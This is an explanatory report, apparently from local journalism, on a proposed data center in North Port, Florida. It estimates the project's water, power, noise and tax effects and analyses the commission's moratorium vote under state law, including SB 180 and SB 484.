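Companies and researchers report cooling water in liters per kilowatt-hour. Microsoft has reported an average of about 0.3 liters for its data centers worldwide, many of them in cooler and drier places than Florida. Engineers have long quoted 1.8 liters as an industry average. A third estimate comes from the dispute over the 1,200 MW project in Fort Meade. WUSF's *Fort Meade is one step closer* (2026) reports that a critic asked what would happen if the developer turned out to need 5 million to 8 million gallons a day. Dividing those numbers by 24 gives the equivalent for 50 MW.

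| Basis of the estimate | Gallons a day at 50 MW | Share of the 2.9 million allocation |
|---|---|---|
| Applicant's figure, cooling unclear | 15,500 | 0.5% |
| 0.3 liters per kilowatt-hour | 95,000 | 3% |
| Fort Meade critic, scaled down | 208,000 to 333,000 | 7% to 11% |
| 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour | 571,000 | 20% |

The critic's numbers were part of a hypothetical question and are weak evidence by themselves, though they fall between the two averages. The highest figure is physically plausible. Removing all the heat from a 50 MW load by evaporation would take about 470,000 gallons a day, and cooling towers use more than that because operators must regularly drain some of the water to keep salts from building up.

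A closed-loop cooling system could reduce the water used for cooling to nearly zero. The Fort Meade developer promised one, and the critic replied that every existing AI data center, including those with closed loops, uses far more water than the developer's figure. She also said that some water would evaporate or leak. In DeSoto County, the chief executive of the company proposing a data center told Suncoast Searchlight that it might use anywhere from zero to 3 million gallons a day. Three million gallons a day is more than North Port's entire allocation from the authority. With a range that wide, the company has probably not settled on a cooling design.

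Water use depends on the electrical load as much as on the cooling method. At the density of the Fort Meade project, North Port's seven buildings would draw about 240 MW. With evaporative cooling at 1.8 liters per kilowatt-hour, they would need about 2.7 million gallons a day, nearly the whole allocation. That combination is unlikely, but an estimate in an application does not rule it out, as a limit on water use written into an approval would.

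Residents raised these objections during a drought. The Southwest Florida Water Management District, the public agency that regulates water use in the region, declared a shortage in November 2025 and raised it to its current phase, "extreme," in April, according to Suncoast Searchlight's *Southwest Florida water restrictions extended until October* (2026). The region was 11.4 inches short of rain in May, and public water supplies were "extremely low," according to the district's *District Water Restrictions*. Everyone, including people with private wells, could water a lawn only one day a week, between 8 p.m. and 4 a.m. Houses on less than an acre could water either before midnight or after, but not both, according to the district's *District Extends Modified Phase III Water Shortage*. The order was due to expire on October 1, but the district extended it a second time, according to Bayles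 (2026), *Watering restrictions to remain in place until March 2027*.

Putting half an inch of water on a 5,000-square-foot lawn takes about 1,560 gallons. The applicant's estimate of daily water use is enough for ten such lawns. The highest estimate for cooling is enough to water about 2,560 lawns once a week.

The amounts are less alarming for the region as a whole. The water authority's larger reservoir holds up to 6 billion gallons, and a year of cooling at the highest rate would take about 3.5 percent of that. But evaporative cooling needs the most water in hot weather, and southwest Florida's spring is hot and dry, so the heaviest demand could come when the reservoir and rivers are near their lowest. The workshop did not settle whether North Port's own pipes and treatment plants could supply the campus then.

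### Electricity

Duval slightly exaggerated in comparing 50 MW with the electricity use of all the homes in North Port. At Florida's average of around 13,000 kilowatt-hours a year per home, a constant 50 MW would supply about 34,000 of the city's roughly 40,000 homes.

His comparison shows roughly how large the project is, but it does not mean those homes would go short of power. FPL's customers across Florida draw close to 28,000 MW at the summer peak, and 50 MW would add about 0.2 percent. A shortage is more likely in the local lines and substations. FPL's system study is supposed to find such problems. Before connecting a large customer, the utility also determines when it can meet the requested demand.

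Residents worried more about who would pay. In an interview that FPL (2026) published on its own website in January, the company's president, Scott Bores, said that the "cost-causer" should pay for the new power plants and batteries a data center needs. FPL has special rates for this purpose, with the following main terms, according to a slide that FPL (2026) prepared for a county commission in July:

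- The customer signs a contract for 20 years and gives two years' notice before leaving.
- It pays an "incremental generation charge" for the new power plants it makes necessary. In certain zones this is $11.67 per kilowatt, and FPL calculates it separately for other places.
- It pays a minimum bill, consisting of the whole generation charge and 70 percent of the demand charge for the power it contracted for, even if it uses less.
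- If it leaves early, it pays the rest of the 20 years' generation charge at once.
- It provides collateral worth five years of the generation charge if its credit rating is at least BBB, the lowest investment grade, and ten years otherwise.

The demand charge in the zones with a fixed generation charge is $14.61 per kilowatt, according to another slide in which FPL (2026) compared its two large-customer rates. Suppose Deep Park qualified for that rate at 50 MW and, as is usual, both charges applied monthly. The generation charge would be

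50,000 × $11.67 = $583,500 a month,

or about $7 million a year and $140 million over 20 years. The minimum bill would be

$583,500 + 0.7 × 50,000 × $14.61 ≈ $1.09 million a month,

before the data center used any electricity.

The collateral would be about $35 million for a customer with good credit and $70 million for one without. North Port Holdings 300 paid $1.74 million for its land in 2022. The company would have trouble meeting FPL's terms unless it has a wealthy parent company or finds a tenant with strong credit. These rates would discourage speculative projects, which addresses much of the fear that FPL would build a power plant for a data center that never opened and then charge everyone else for it.

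The protection has gaps, and the project is close to one of them. The special rates apply only to large customers that use power steadily. FPL put the threshold at "in excess of 50 MW" on one slide and "50 MW or higher" on the other, so at exactly 50 MW, Deep Park's rate would depend on which wording applied. The customer's average demand must also be at least 85 percent of its peak (a load factor of 85 percent), or 42.5 MW for a 50 MW peak. A campus with many offices, or one that filled slowly with tenants, might fall short of that.

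A developer might also try to stay below the threshold by connecting each of seven buildings separately. SB 484 forbids splitting a single load to do this, according to the Compute Law Blog.

A data center that does not qualify for the special rates would presumably pay the cheaper, ordinary rate for large businesses. FPL's first proposal, in 2025, would have charged data centers over 66 percent more than other high-demand customers, Florida Politics reported. FPL originally planned to close its large-business rate to data centers but dropped that plan in a proposed settlement with Walmart, Wawa and other large customers, according to the Energy and Policy Institute, an advocacy group that often criticizes utilities. The institute also cited a calculation by the Office of Public Counsel, the state office that represents utility customers, that the settlement gave large businesses nearly $1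 billion in subsidies at the expense of families and small businesses. That figure covers the entire settlement and does not show what data centers alone would cost other customers.

If a company with a poor credit rating went bankrupt soon after FPL built a power plant for it, the ten years of collateral would cover only half of the generation charge. For a company with a good rating, the collateral would cover only a quarter, though such a company is less likely to fail. FPL would have to find another buyer for the power or, if state regulators let it, recover the rest from its other customers.

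Nobody can yet check these rules against experience in Florida. Bores said in January that large data centers "haven't quite made it to Florida yet," and the rates were new. The residents' fears have some support elsewhere. Spotlight PA (2026) reported, in a story on the two-year moratorium in Prince George's County, Maryland, that data centers' demand for electricity has driven utility bills higher. But Maryland belongs to a regional market in which utilities buy generating capacity at a common auction, so new demand in one state can raise prices in another. FPL owns most of its power plants and recovers their cost through rates that state regulators approve. Under that system, a large customer can raise other people's bills only if regulators set its charges too low, so the details of the rates matter more in Florida than in Maryland.

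FPL also has reasons to want data centers, because it earns a return on the plants and lines it builds, and serving customers gives it a reason to build more. Bores said FPL has a legal obligation to serve anyone who moves into its area. North Port therefore cannot expect FPL to turn down a customer that accepts FPL's terms, and a city that objects to a data center's demand has to rely on its own land-use rules.

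Under SB 484, published in Laws of Florida's *Ch. 2026-65* (2026), a utility's contracts and policies cannot stop it from cutting power to a large customer to keep the grid stable or protect the public. In a hurricane or other emergency, FPL could therefore disconnect the data center while homes kept their electricity. The data center would then start its diesel generators.

### Noise and diesel exhaust

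Residents expected a constant hum from cooling equipment and transformers, and louder noise from the generators. Nick Tsinoremas, who directs a data science institute at the University of Miami, called data center noise "something that can be manageable," according to WUSF's *DeSantis, Trump weigh impact of AI data centers as outrage builds* (2026). He was talking about a proposed data center in Palm Beach County that more than 8,000 people had signed a petition against. His expertise is in computing, not acoustics, and North Port had no noise study to check his opinion.

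The effect of distance on generator noise can be roughly estimated. Each doubling of distance from a small source lowers the sound level by about 6 decibels, and 20 equally loud machines together are about 13 decibels louder than one. Manufacturers commonly sell large generators in enclosures that limit the noise to about 75 decibels at 23 feet. Twenty of them, enough to back up 50 MW, would together produce the equivalent of 88 decibels at that distance.

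If the 112-acre site were a square, each side would be about 2,200 feet long, and the center would be about 1,100 feet from the edge. From generators at the center, the noise at the edge would be

88 − 20 × log₁₀(1,100 ÷ 23) ≈ 54 decibels.

Half a mile away the noise would be about 47 decibels, below the nighttime limit of 50 or 55 that many cities set for residential areas. Homes just past the boundary could be near that limit with every generator running. Walls and trees would reduce the noise further. Generators near the edge of the site would be much louder for the neighbors, the first of whom might be residents of Deep Park's own 107 acres of housing.

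That is the noise during a power failure. On ordinary nights the sound would come from chillers and fans, which run constantly and may be quieter overall but harder to ignore. The decibel scale usually used for noise limits gives little weight to low-pitched sound, because human ears are less sensitive to it, so a data center can meet a limit while people indoors still hear a hum. Langdon's proposal to extend the noise ordinance to the sounds a typical data center makes would address this better than a general limit, if the city measured low frequencies separately.

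Several speakers asked for substantial setbacks from homes, and distance does reduce noise. Moving equipment from 500 feet to 1,000 feet from a home lowers its noise there by 6 decibels.

The exhaust depends on how often the generators run. Under federal rules, an emergency generator may run for up to 100 hours a year for testing and maintenance, with no limit in a real emergency. Suppose an operator tests each of 20 generators for an hour a month. That adds up to 240 engine-hours a year. A three-day blackout would take

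20 generators × 72 hours = 1,440 engine-hours,

six times as much in less than a week. A large diesel generator burns about 0.07 gallons of fuel for each kilowatt-hour it produces, so a 50 MW load would need about 3,500 gallons an hour, or 84,000 gallons a day. That is roughly ten tanker trucks a day, at a time when storm debris might block the roads and when hospitals and gas stations would also be waiting for fuel.

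The type of engine greatly affects how much a generator pollutes. Emergency generators of this size may meet an older federal standard that allows about 6.4 grams of nitrogen oxides and unburned fuel combined per kilowatt-hour. These gases irritate the lungs and help form smog. The newest standard for large generators allows 0.67 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour. At full load, 20 engines could emit about 700 pounds of the combined pollutants an hour under the older standard, compared with about 75 pounds of nitrogen oxides under the newer one. A city might not be able to set engine standards, but it could ask a developer to commit to cleaner engines in an agreement.

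The caller who blamed "polluting generators" for harming people's health was right about the pollutant, but in a normal year the engines would be off almost all the time. The objection is stronger for a long blackout after a hurricane, when many people nearby would have their windows open because they had no air conditioning.

### Wildlife and the watershed

Lori Lynch told the commissioners that the area has scrub-jays and that seven species of bees are on an extinction list. The Florida scrub-jay is a threatened bird that lives only in Florida, in low oak scrub on dry, sandy soil. Doleatto's list of protected species from the applicant's environmental assessment does not include it. But the consultant found possible gopher tortoise burrows, and tortoises also prefer dry, sandy ground, so a survey for the bird would be a reasonable request. The bees are a weaker example, because Lynch may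 have been thinking of seven species found only in Hawaii, which the federal government listed as endangered in 2016.

Doleatto reported that other residents were concerned about the Myakkahatchee Creek and Myakka River watershed. This is partly a drinking-water problem, since the city takes water from the creek. Runoff from roofs and parking lots carries oil, metals and sediment, and a data center also stores diesel fuel in large tanks. The applicant's 22.5 acres of stormwater ponds would let some of the pollution settle out. Whether they are big enough depends on the soil, the slope and the size of the storms the engineers designed for. The missing environmental speakers could have answered questions like this.

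Much of the habitat damage would come from clearing the land and would be about the same for a warehouse or an apartment complex, which the city already allows there. The harm specific to a data center would come from noise and all-night lighting, which can disturb animals that hunt in the dark. The Florida bonneted bat, one of the species that might use the property, finds insects by echolocation and could be sensitive to both. Residents asked for independent environmental and hydrological studies, one of their easiest requests to justify because the only assessment came from the applicant's consultant.

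### Tax revenue and jobs

Supporters argued that data centers help a city's budget because they add taxable property but few residents who need services. Houses usually hurt it, because their residents need parks, police and roads. This is a serious argument in a city as residential as North Port.

The city's property tax rate has been a little under 4 mills in recent years. A mill is one dollar of tax for every $1,000 of taxable value. Building a data center commonly costs $10 million or more per megawatt, not counting the servers, so a 50 MW campus might cost $500 million. If the county appraised it at that amount, the city would receive

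$500,000,000 × 0.004 = $2 million a year,

or slightly less at the actual rate. That is about $20 a year for each resident. The county and the school district would collect their own taxes as well.

Florida also taxes business equipment, including servers. A billion dollars' worth of new servers could bring the city almost $4 million more in the first year. But servers lose value quickly, so the revenue would fall each year until the owner replaced them. A city that used the first year's revenue to hire permanent staff could run short of money a few years later, which gives some support to Lookoff's warning about spending the money as soon as it arrives.

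The state's tax exemption complicates the supporters' case. Since 2017, Florida has let qualifying data centers buy construction materials, computers, software and electricity free of sales tax. Until 2025, a data center needed a load of 15 MW and an investment of $150 million within five years to qualify, according to Ryan's *HB 7031 Eliminates Sales Tax Exemption for Data Centers Under 100 Megawatts* (2025). Lawmakers then raised the minimum load to 100 MW and extended the application deadline from June 30, 2027, to June 30, 2037, according to the Florida Senate's summary. PolitiFact reported that the change limited the tax break to hyperscale projects.

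A 50 MW data center would therefore pay full sales tax. At the state's 6 percent rate, it would owe $60 million on $1 billion of servers, and most of that would go to the state rather than North Port. The much larger projects that lawmakers chose to encourage would pay less sales tax per dollar spent.

The exemption also gives the owner a reason to increase the campus's computing load. If the load reached 100 MW, the owner could save tens of millions of dollars on its next purchase of servers. The seven buildings appear large enough for that much equipment. Both supporters counting on the tax revenue from a 50 MW project and opponents worried about a larger one have reason to want the maximum load in writing.

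Jobs are harder to estimate, because the published parts of the application give no number. The smaller Pasco data center's estimated restroom water use, about 550 gallons a day, suggests about 37 workers at 15 gallons each. With the same number of workers per square foot, North Port's campus would employ about 165. This estimate is indirect, and some of those workers would be on different shifts, but it fits an ordinary data center much better than an "employment epicenter."

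The project's 123,200 square feet of offices could hold about 700 workers, at about 175 square feet per person. Most of the project's permanent jobs would therefore depend on finding companies to fill the offices, and those companies would not need to be next to a data center. A resident hoping for a technology career closer to home would want to know whether the developer had prospective office tenants or had included the space because the city's plan favors employment.

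Construction would employ far more people for a year or two, though many would probably be specialists from outside the city. Some speakers wanted the developer to guarantee that it would pay for infrastructure and for removing the buildings at the end of their life. Without such guarantees, a new water main or an abandoned substation could cost the city several years of the tax revenue that supporters were counting on.

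### Surveillance

Many opponents associated the project with surveillance. According to Bookstein, commenters said that AI and surveillance technologies were driving the demand for data centers.

The application does not support Faircloth's claim that this would be a military surveillance center. According to the City of North Port, the proposed use is "data center operations" and related activities for the site's operations, maintenance and security. "Security" here most likely means fences, guards and cameras to protect the computers. But no tenant was known, so nobody could rule out a government agency or a camera company as a customer. A tenant can also change after a building opens, and a landlord who rents out space and power may not know what the customers' computers are doing.

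Stopping the project would probably have little effect on surveillance in North Port. A camera on a city street can send its images to servers in any state, and companies such as Flock rent storage from large cloud providers. Residents who object to license plate readers could have more effect by asking the commissioners about the city's camera contracts, including how long the company may keep the images and which other police departments can search them.

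## The vote and the application already on file

All five commissioners wanted to pause new data center applications, but they disagreed about Deep Park, the project that had prompted the pause. In July they had voted unanimously for a moratorium that would cover applications already submitted. On August 31, after hearing from the city attorney, four of them accepted a narrower one.

### The resubmission

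The developer resubmitted its plans online a few minutes into the hearing. The city had previously "rejected" the application, Suncoast Searchlight reported, and the new filing created a legal problem for the commissioners. The city described the earlier step more mildly on its web page about the project, saying that staff had carried out a "sufficiency review" and were waiting for the company to supply what was missing.

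A sufficiency review checks whether an application contains enough information for the city's departments to judge it. Staff do not decide at that stage whether the project is acceptable. In a 2024 draft of its review procedures, North Port gave staff 30 days for the check and the applicant another 30 days to fix any problems. Staff would deny the application if the problems were not fixed by then.

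If the final code kept those periods, staff had until about August 19 to respond to the July 20 filing, and the company had to answer by about September 18 at the latest, before the second reading on September 22. If staff had responded by the end of July, the company's deadline would have fallen around the time of the hearing. The company may have timed its answer to get ahead of the vote, but an ordinary deadline would explain the timing just as well.

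Whether staff rejected the application or only found it insufficient matters legally. A company that answers a list of deficiencies keeps its original filing date, which for Deep Park was the evening before the commissioners took up the moratorium. If staff had denied the application, the August 31 filing would have been a new one, made when the moratorium was already up for a vote. Sarasota County has a separate code for land outside the cities, and Zoneomics' *Development Review Procedures* is an online copy of its rules. Under those rules, an owner who wants to revive a closed application must file again, pay again and meet whatever rules are then in force.

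North Port's web page and the city attorney's advice both treat Deep Park as a single continuing application, so the July date probably stands.

### Stopping, exempting or reviewing the project

A complete stop would have frozen the application. The City of Lakeland (2026) wrote its moratorium this way, covering "any pending application" without a final permit or development order. Staff would not have had to check the plans against rules that the commission intended to replace. The company also could not have finished its review during the pause and had a plan ready for approval as soon as the pause ended.

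Continued review could help the company in court. The company would spend money answering the city's comments and might then argue that the city had encouraged that spending. The argument would be weak if the ordinance warned from the start that no approval would follow, but stopping the review completely would prevent it.

Exempting Deep Park would have carried the least legal risk. On its attorney's advice, DeSoto County left pending applications out of its moratorium, Suncoast Searchlight reported. An exemption would arguably also have been fairer, since the owner applied under the rules that existed at the time. But Deep Park was North Port's only known data center application, so the moratorium would then have covered only future proposals. North Port also lets staff approve some projects without a commission vote. If Deep Park qualified, staff could have approved it before the commissioners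 wrote any rules for data centers.

The commissioners chose to let staff review the application while the city withheld final approval. The company can still correct the application's deficiencies, and staff can press it for the electrical load and the cooling design, which the revised filing left out. Staff can also test draft rules on a real set of plans.

This arrangement also saves the company some time. After a complete stop, the application would need another check of up to 30 days and then a decision period of 120 or 180 days under state law, five to seven months in all. With the review already done, approval could come soon after the pause ended. In the meantime, the company would be paying engineers and consultants without knowing which rules its plans must meet.

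### The attorney's warning and the vote

City attorney Michael Fuino advised against the complete stop. He told the commissioners that if they banned a project already in the application process, the city could face a long and expensive lawsuit that it would have difficulty winning. According to Doleatto, his reason was that applicants ordinarily get a chance to fix the problems staff find. A complete stop would take that chance away partway through the process.

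North Port already faced a landowner's lawsuit over its development code. The Institute for Justice's *Complaint* (2026), which the libertarian law firm filed in federal court in June, challenges a ban on single-family homes in one of the city's zoning districts. The owner, Arthur Yatsko, wants the court to stop the city from enforcing the ban on his property. The case shows that owners in North Port are willing to sue, but it does not involve data centers or make Fuino's prediction more likely to be right.

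Commissioner Phil Stokes wanted the moratorium to apply to Deep Park and also wanted staff to keep reviewing the project. "I can't stand by and support this project moving forward without regulation," he said. He had wanted its details since July, and a review is the city's main way of getting them.

Demetrius Petrow cast the only vote against the ordinance because he wanted the pause to stop the application already on file entirely. He was holding to the terms all five commissioners had approved in July. With four votes in favor, he could object without putting the moratorium at risk. Two more votes against would have defeated the measure, and developers could have kept filing applications.

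David Duval voted yes even though Fuino could not tell him whether a separate exemption for hurricane-damaged property covered Deep Park. Mayor Pete Emrich and Vice Mayor Barbara Langdon also voted yes, but news reports of the hearing do not give their reasons. Langdon had called the moratorium "already retroactive" in July, but the ordinance she voted for on August 31 was only partly retroactive.

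The commissioners were also under political pressure. One speaker promised to remember "forever" the name of anyone who voted to bring data centers to the city. Suncoast Searchlight reported that officials indicated Deep Park would have a hard time winning approval. That may have reassured opponents, but a company suing over a denial could cite such remarks as evidence that officials had made up their minds before the review was finished.

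### What the "exception" covers

Doleatto reported that under the compromise the company could continue through processing and technical review, but the city could not grant final approval during the 18 months. Suncoast Searchlight called the compromise an "exception" for the proposal, and Bookstein called it a "carve-out." A reader could take either word to mean that the moratorium did not apply to Deep Park at all, which would contradict Doleatto's account.

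All three paraphrased the ordinance instead of quoting the clause. Doleatto's version is the most specific, and she repeated it on September 10, after the revised plans came out. It also fits what the commissioners said. Petrow objected to letting the review continue, but if the city had been free to approve the project the next month, he would more likely have objected to that. Stokes said he could not support the project going forward without regulation, so he had little reason to vote for a full exemption. The three accounts are compatible if the exception applied only to the freeze on processing applications and left the freeze on approvals in place.

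Bookstein added that the city would use the 18 months to draft stricter rules on water, power and noise, and that the developer would have to meet them to get final approval. Doleatto did not report that requirement, and withholding approval would not automatically create it. The City of North Port's *Unified Land Development Code* (2024), which last replaced the city's development rules, applied its new requirements to applications begun after it took effect, with some exceptions. If the commissioners used the same wording for data centers, Deep Park, filed in July 2026, could fall outside the new rules. The city would then have delayed the project for 18 months and still have to judge it by the old code. To avoid that, the commissioners would have to state explicitly that the new rules cover pending applications, and a court would have to accept it.

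### When a city can change the rules on an applicant

Buying land in Florida does not give the owner a right to keep its existing zoning. An owner who wants to hold a city to its old rules usually has to prove equitable estoppel, which the Florida Supreme Court applied in *Hollywood Beach Hotel Co. v. City of Hollywood* (1976). The owner must have relied in good faith on something the government did or failed to do, and must have spent or committed so much as a result that taking the right away would be highly unjust.

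North Port Holdings 300 would have trouble passing that test. The city had approved nothing, so the company had no permit to rely on. The comprehensive plan already set the land aside for large employers when the company bought it, but courts generally do not treat a purchase under favorable zoning as enough. The company has presumably spent a good deal on engineers and consultants, but much of that work must have come before the July filing, when the city had not yet responded to any plans.

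A city can also sometimes enforce a rule it has not yet adopted, which Florida lawyers call "zoning in progress." In *Smith v. City of Clearwater* (1980), the state appeals court whose district includes Sarasota County accepted that a city may refuse a permit because of a pending zoning change. The responsible staff must be actively working on the change, and the council must at least know that they are, but the change does not have to be formally before the council.

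By this test, the company filed in time by less than a day. It applied on the evening of July 20, and the commissioners ordered the moratorium on July 21. An item on the next day's agenda probably doesn't count as the active work the court meant. The city would have a much better case if staff were drafting restrictions before July 20 with the commissioners' knowledge, which dated drafts or emails could prove.

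Other Florida governments have set different cutoffs for pending applications. Mills reported in *Citrus County moves toward data center pause as concerns grow* that the county's attorneys advised that its moratorium would not apply to a rezoning application filed before commissioners began discussing the pause. That rule would have exempted Deep Park. Palm Beach County (2026) proposed to cover any application that staff had not yet found sufficient, which would have included Deep Park on the night of the hearing.

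The law is less clear when an owner applies first and the city changes its rules before deciding. Filing an application does not normally entitle anyone to a permit, but Florida judges have sometimes sided with owners when officials stalled until a new ordinance was ready. The company's lawyers could point to the July motion, in which the commissioners deliberately included applications already submitted when they knew of only one. The city would answer that it had no data center standards and that several nearby governments were pausing at the same time. It would also say that it was still reviewing the plans, an argument it could not have made if it had imposed a complete stop.

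### What the owner could claim

A company that could not force an approval might still seek compensation under the Bert Harris Act, which the City of North Port lists among the state laws relevant to the project. The act lets property owners seek compensation when a rule significantly restricts the use of their land, even if the restriction is not a "taking" under the Constitution.

The act generally excludes temporary effects, but an effect on development that lasts longer than one year may count as an "inordinate burden," depending on the circumstances. North Port's 18-month pause exceeds that one-year threshold. A one-year moratorium like Lakeland's would exceed it only if the city extended the moratorium.

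The company would still have to show that the pause burdened an existing use of the land or a vested right. The act counts a future use as existing if it is reasonably foreseeable, is not speculative, suits the property and its surroundings, and has already raised the land's market value. The designation for industry and employment helps the company's case, but the lack of a known tenant or a firm electrical load makes the data center look more speculative.

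The amount at stake would depend on how much the delay lowered the land's value. Suppose that the site would sell for $10 million if a buyer could get approval for a data center right away, and that investors in land want a return of 10 percent a year. An 18-month wait would lower its value today to

$10 million ÷ 1.10^1.5 ≈ $8.7 million,

a loss of about $1.3 million. The $10 million price is invented, and an appraiser might find a much higher or lower one. Under a permanent ban, the loss would be the whole difference between the land's value for a data center and its value for other uses, which could be several times as much.

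Before suing under the act, an owner has to send the city a claim with an appraisal and wait at least 90 days. In that time the city must make a settlement offer, which can include changes to what the owner may build. A dispute could therefore end in a negotiated approval, with limits on noise or water use, without a judge ruling on the moratorium.

A constitutional claim would be harder to win. In *Tahoe-Sierra Preservation Council v. Tahoe Regional Planning Agency* (2002), the U.S. Supreme Court ruled that a 32-month building moratorium around Lake Tahoe was not automatically a taking. Courts instead weigh the economic harm, the owner's reasonable expectations and the kind of government action. The justices suggested that pauses longer than a year may deserve special skepticism. But North Port's moratorium covers only data centers, so the company could still pursue the hotels, warehouses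 and housing that the city allows on its land.

Fuino's warning is therefore stronger on procedure than on money. The company filed before the moratorium and was entitled to finish the process, but its claim to compensation would have been uncertain. The compromise addresses his procedural complaint about the chance to fix deficiencies. It does much less to address a claim for delay, because the company must still wait the full 18 months for approval.

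### The state's deadline for a decision

Section 166.033 of the Florida Statutes also limits how long a city can take to decide on an application. The city has 30 days to check whether the application is complete. Once it is, the city must approve it, approve it with conditions or deny it within 120 days, or within 180 days if the decision requires a public hearing.

If staff took the full 30 days to check the August 31 filing and then found it complete, the decision period would have begun on September 30, 2026. The city would have until January 28, 2027, if staff could make the decision, or March 29, 2027, if it needed a hearing. Eighteen months from the scheduled second reading is March 22, 2028, so the city would be withholding approval for about a year past the later deadline, or nearly 14 months past the earlier one.

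The city therefore cannot observe both the pause and the deadlines unless something suspends the deadlines or the company agrees to wait. A city ordinance cannot override a state statute, so the moratorium does not by itself extend the deadlines. They do not start running until an application is complete, and staff could find the revised plans insufficient again, but they could not keep doing so for 18 months because the statute limits repeated requests for information. An applicant who believes the city lacks authority to request something can also insist that it process the application as it stands.

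If the city missed the deadline, the application would not be automatically approved, because the statute does not provide for that. Since 2025, a city that misses the deadline has had to refund part of the application fee, and eventually all of it, but the refund is small compared with the cost of a data center. The greater risk is that the company would ask a judge to order a decision. The city could then deny the application, citing the moratorium, which would come close to the outright block that Fuino had advised against.

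The statute also lets the city and the applicant agree in writing to a reasonable extension. The company might accept one because it may have to wait months for Florida Power & Light's grid study anyway, and a developer without a tenant may not be in a hurry to build. It could ask for something in return, such as a written promise that the city will judge Deep Park by the rules in force on July 20, 2026.

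## Whether state law allows the moratorium

A clause on page six of the ordinance exempts building and rebuilding on land affected by Hurricanes Debby, Helene or Milton, which struck Florida in 2024. The city included the clause to comply with SB 180, a 2025 state law that limits new local restrictions on development after those storms. On August 31, Commissioner David Duval asked city attorney Michael Fuino whether the clause covered Deep Park, and Fuino said he did not know, Suncoast Searchlight reported. "That's definitely something we should know," Duval replied, and he asked how the commissioners could vote without an answer.

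If the clause covered Deep Park, the city could approve the project during the pause. Fuino had also had some time to look into it because, according to WSLR, the July 21 proposal already excluded hurricane-damaged property.

The answer depends partly on whether the storms damaged this land and what the law counts as damage. But SB 180 also places restrictions on cities that don't depend on damage, and those could matter more to North Port.

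### What SB 180 forbids

Section 28 of the Florida Legislature's *Senate Bill 180* (2025) applies to every county in the federal disaster declarations for the three hurricanes, and to every city in those counties. That turned out to be all of Florida, according to a commentary in The Invading Sea (2026). Before October 1, 2027, these governments may not "propose or adopt" any of the following:

- a moratorium on construction, reconstruction or redevelopment of property that the hurricanes damaged
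- "more restrictive or burdensome" amendments to a comprehensive plan or land development regulations
- "more restrictive or burdensome" procedures for reviewing or approving a site plan, development permit or development order

The ban on moratoriums protects only damaged property, but the bans on burdensome rules and procedures have no such limit, so they also protect undamaged land. Any measure that violates Section 28 is void from the start, and the section applies retroactively to August 1, 2024, four days before Debby made landfall.

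A city may still enforce a plan change, site plan or permit if the landowner applied for it. This exception does not cover the moratorium, because the city initiated it. North Port and the company could use the exception to agree on limits, since the city could enforce a cap on noise or electrical load that the company included in its own site plan.

Any resident of a city, or the owner of a business there, can sue over a violation. North Port Holdings 300 has a New York mailing address and undeveloped land, so it might have to argue that it owns a business in North Port. It could avoid that argument by finding a resident willing to sue.

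SB 180 also makes it easier for plaintiffs to have a judge suspend a local law before trial. Normally, they have to show a good chance of winning and a risk of harm that money could not repair. Under SB 180, they are entitled to the suspension if their complaint shows a violation. North Port could therefore lose the use of its moratorium long before a court decided whether it was legal.

A successful plaintiff can recover attorney fees, but Section 28 gives the city no such right if it wins. The city can avoid paying the plaintiff's fees by withdrawing a proposed moratorium within 14 days of receiving written notice. If it has already adopted the moratorium, it has 14 days after the notice to announce a repeal and another 14 to carry it out.

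### Whether the exemption is enough

The clause on page six addresses the ban on moratoriums for damaged property, but not the bans on burdensome rules and burdensome procedures. An opponent could argue that the moratorium violates both of those bans.

State law defines land development regulations to include ordinances regulating "any aspect of development," according to the Florida Senate's *Bill Analysis and Fiscal Impact Statement* (2026), so a freeze on applications plausibly qualifies. The special terms for Deep Park look even more like a burdensome procedure, since staff would review a site plan that the city could not approve.

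The city's best reply is that if every moratorium were a burdensome rule or procedure, the Legislature would have had no reason to ban moratoriums separately in SB 180, or to limit that ban to damaged property. Courts generally avoid interpretations that leave part of a law with no effect. Section 18 of the same law, which covers future hurricanes, bans moratoriums on "any property." That broader wording suggests that lawmakers meant the narrower wording in Section 28.

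That seems the better reading, but state officials have applied the bans on burdensome rules broadly. 1000 Friends of Florida's *Local Impacts of SB 180* describes a local policy that the state declared void even though it applied to new development, not to rebuilding after a storm. According to a lawsuit described in Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, the state called an Orange County plan amendment "more restrictive or burdensome" without identifying what it was more restrictive than. These examples come from opponents of SB 180, and the Orange County case involved a comprehensive plan, not a moratorium.

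A closer comparison is Deltona, a city in central Florida that approved a nine-month moratorium on residential development on June 30, 2025, four days after the governor signed SB 180. Developers responded with a notice that they might sue. The notice shows that developers will use the law against a moratorium, but it doesn't indicate how a judge would rule.

On its data center page, the City of North Port describes SB 180 as restricting "construction moratoriums or burdensome development rules." This description does not help the city's case because it leaves out the law's limit to damaged property, on which much of the city's legal position depends.

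### Attempts to change SB 180

State senators tried to narrow the law in 2026 with SB 840, which would have ended Section 28's restrictions on June 30, two months before North Port's hearing. For later hurricanes, the bill would have allowed moratoriums that did not delay repairs to existing structures, and it would have protected only property with damage serious enough to require a permit. The Senate passed the bill on February 19, but it died in a House subcommittee on March 13, according to FastDemocracy's *Land Use Regulations for Local Governments Affected by Natural Disasters*.

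Local governments, including Manatee County, just north of Sarasota County, also sued the state over SB 180, according to WUWF's *25 cities and counties, including Manatee, are suing the state* (2025). They argued that the law was vague and took away their power to manage growth. A judge declined to block the law that December but let a challenge continue, according to WUSF's *Judge refuses to halt growth law* (2025).

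On March 31, 2026, Leon County Circuit Judge Angela Dempsey dismissed most of the main complaint against SB 180, according to Hoodline's *Tallahassee Judge Guts Challenge to Florida Growth Law, but Fight Rages On* (2026). She let Rachel Hildebrand, an Orange County resident, continue to argue that the law was arbitrary and unconstitutionally vague. She also allowed a claim that the law imposed costs on local governments without paying for them to proceed. Hildebrand could sue because her property is across the street from land that SB 180 might allow an owner to redevelop more intensively.

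None of these rulings suspended SB 180. If Hildebrand won on vagueness, the phrase "more restrictive or burdensome" would be the part a court would be most likely to strike down. North Port's main concern would then be the ban on moratoriums for damaged property, which the city's exemption already addresses.

### What SB 484 adds for large data centers

Governor Ron DeSantis signed SB 484 on May 7, 2026. The Florida Legislature's *Senate Bill 484* (2026) uses the 50 MW threshold to define a "large load customer" as well as a large-scale data center. The peak load that counts is the highest average over any 15 minutes, so it can be well above a data center's usual demand. If the 50 MW figure from the hearing was an average, and average demand was 85 percent of the peak, the peak would be

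50 ÷ 0.85 ≈ 59 MW.

When several companies keep their computers in one data center under a colocation agreement, their loads count together, so seven tenants drawing 8 MW each would make up a 56 MW load. The definition relies on a forecast but does not specify who makes it, which gives a developer's estimate a good deal of weight.

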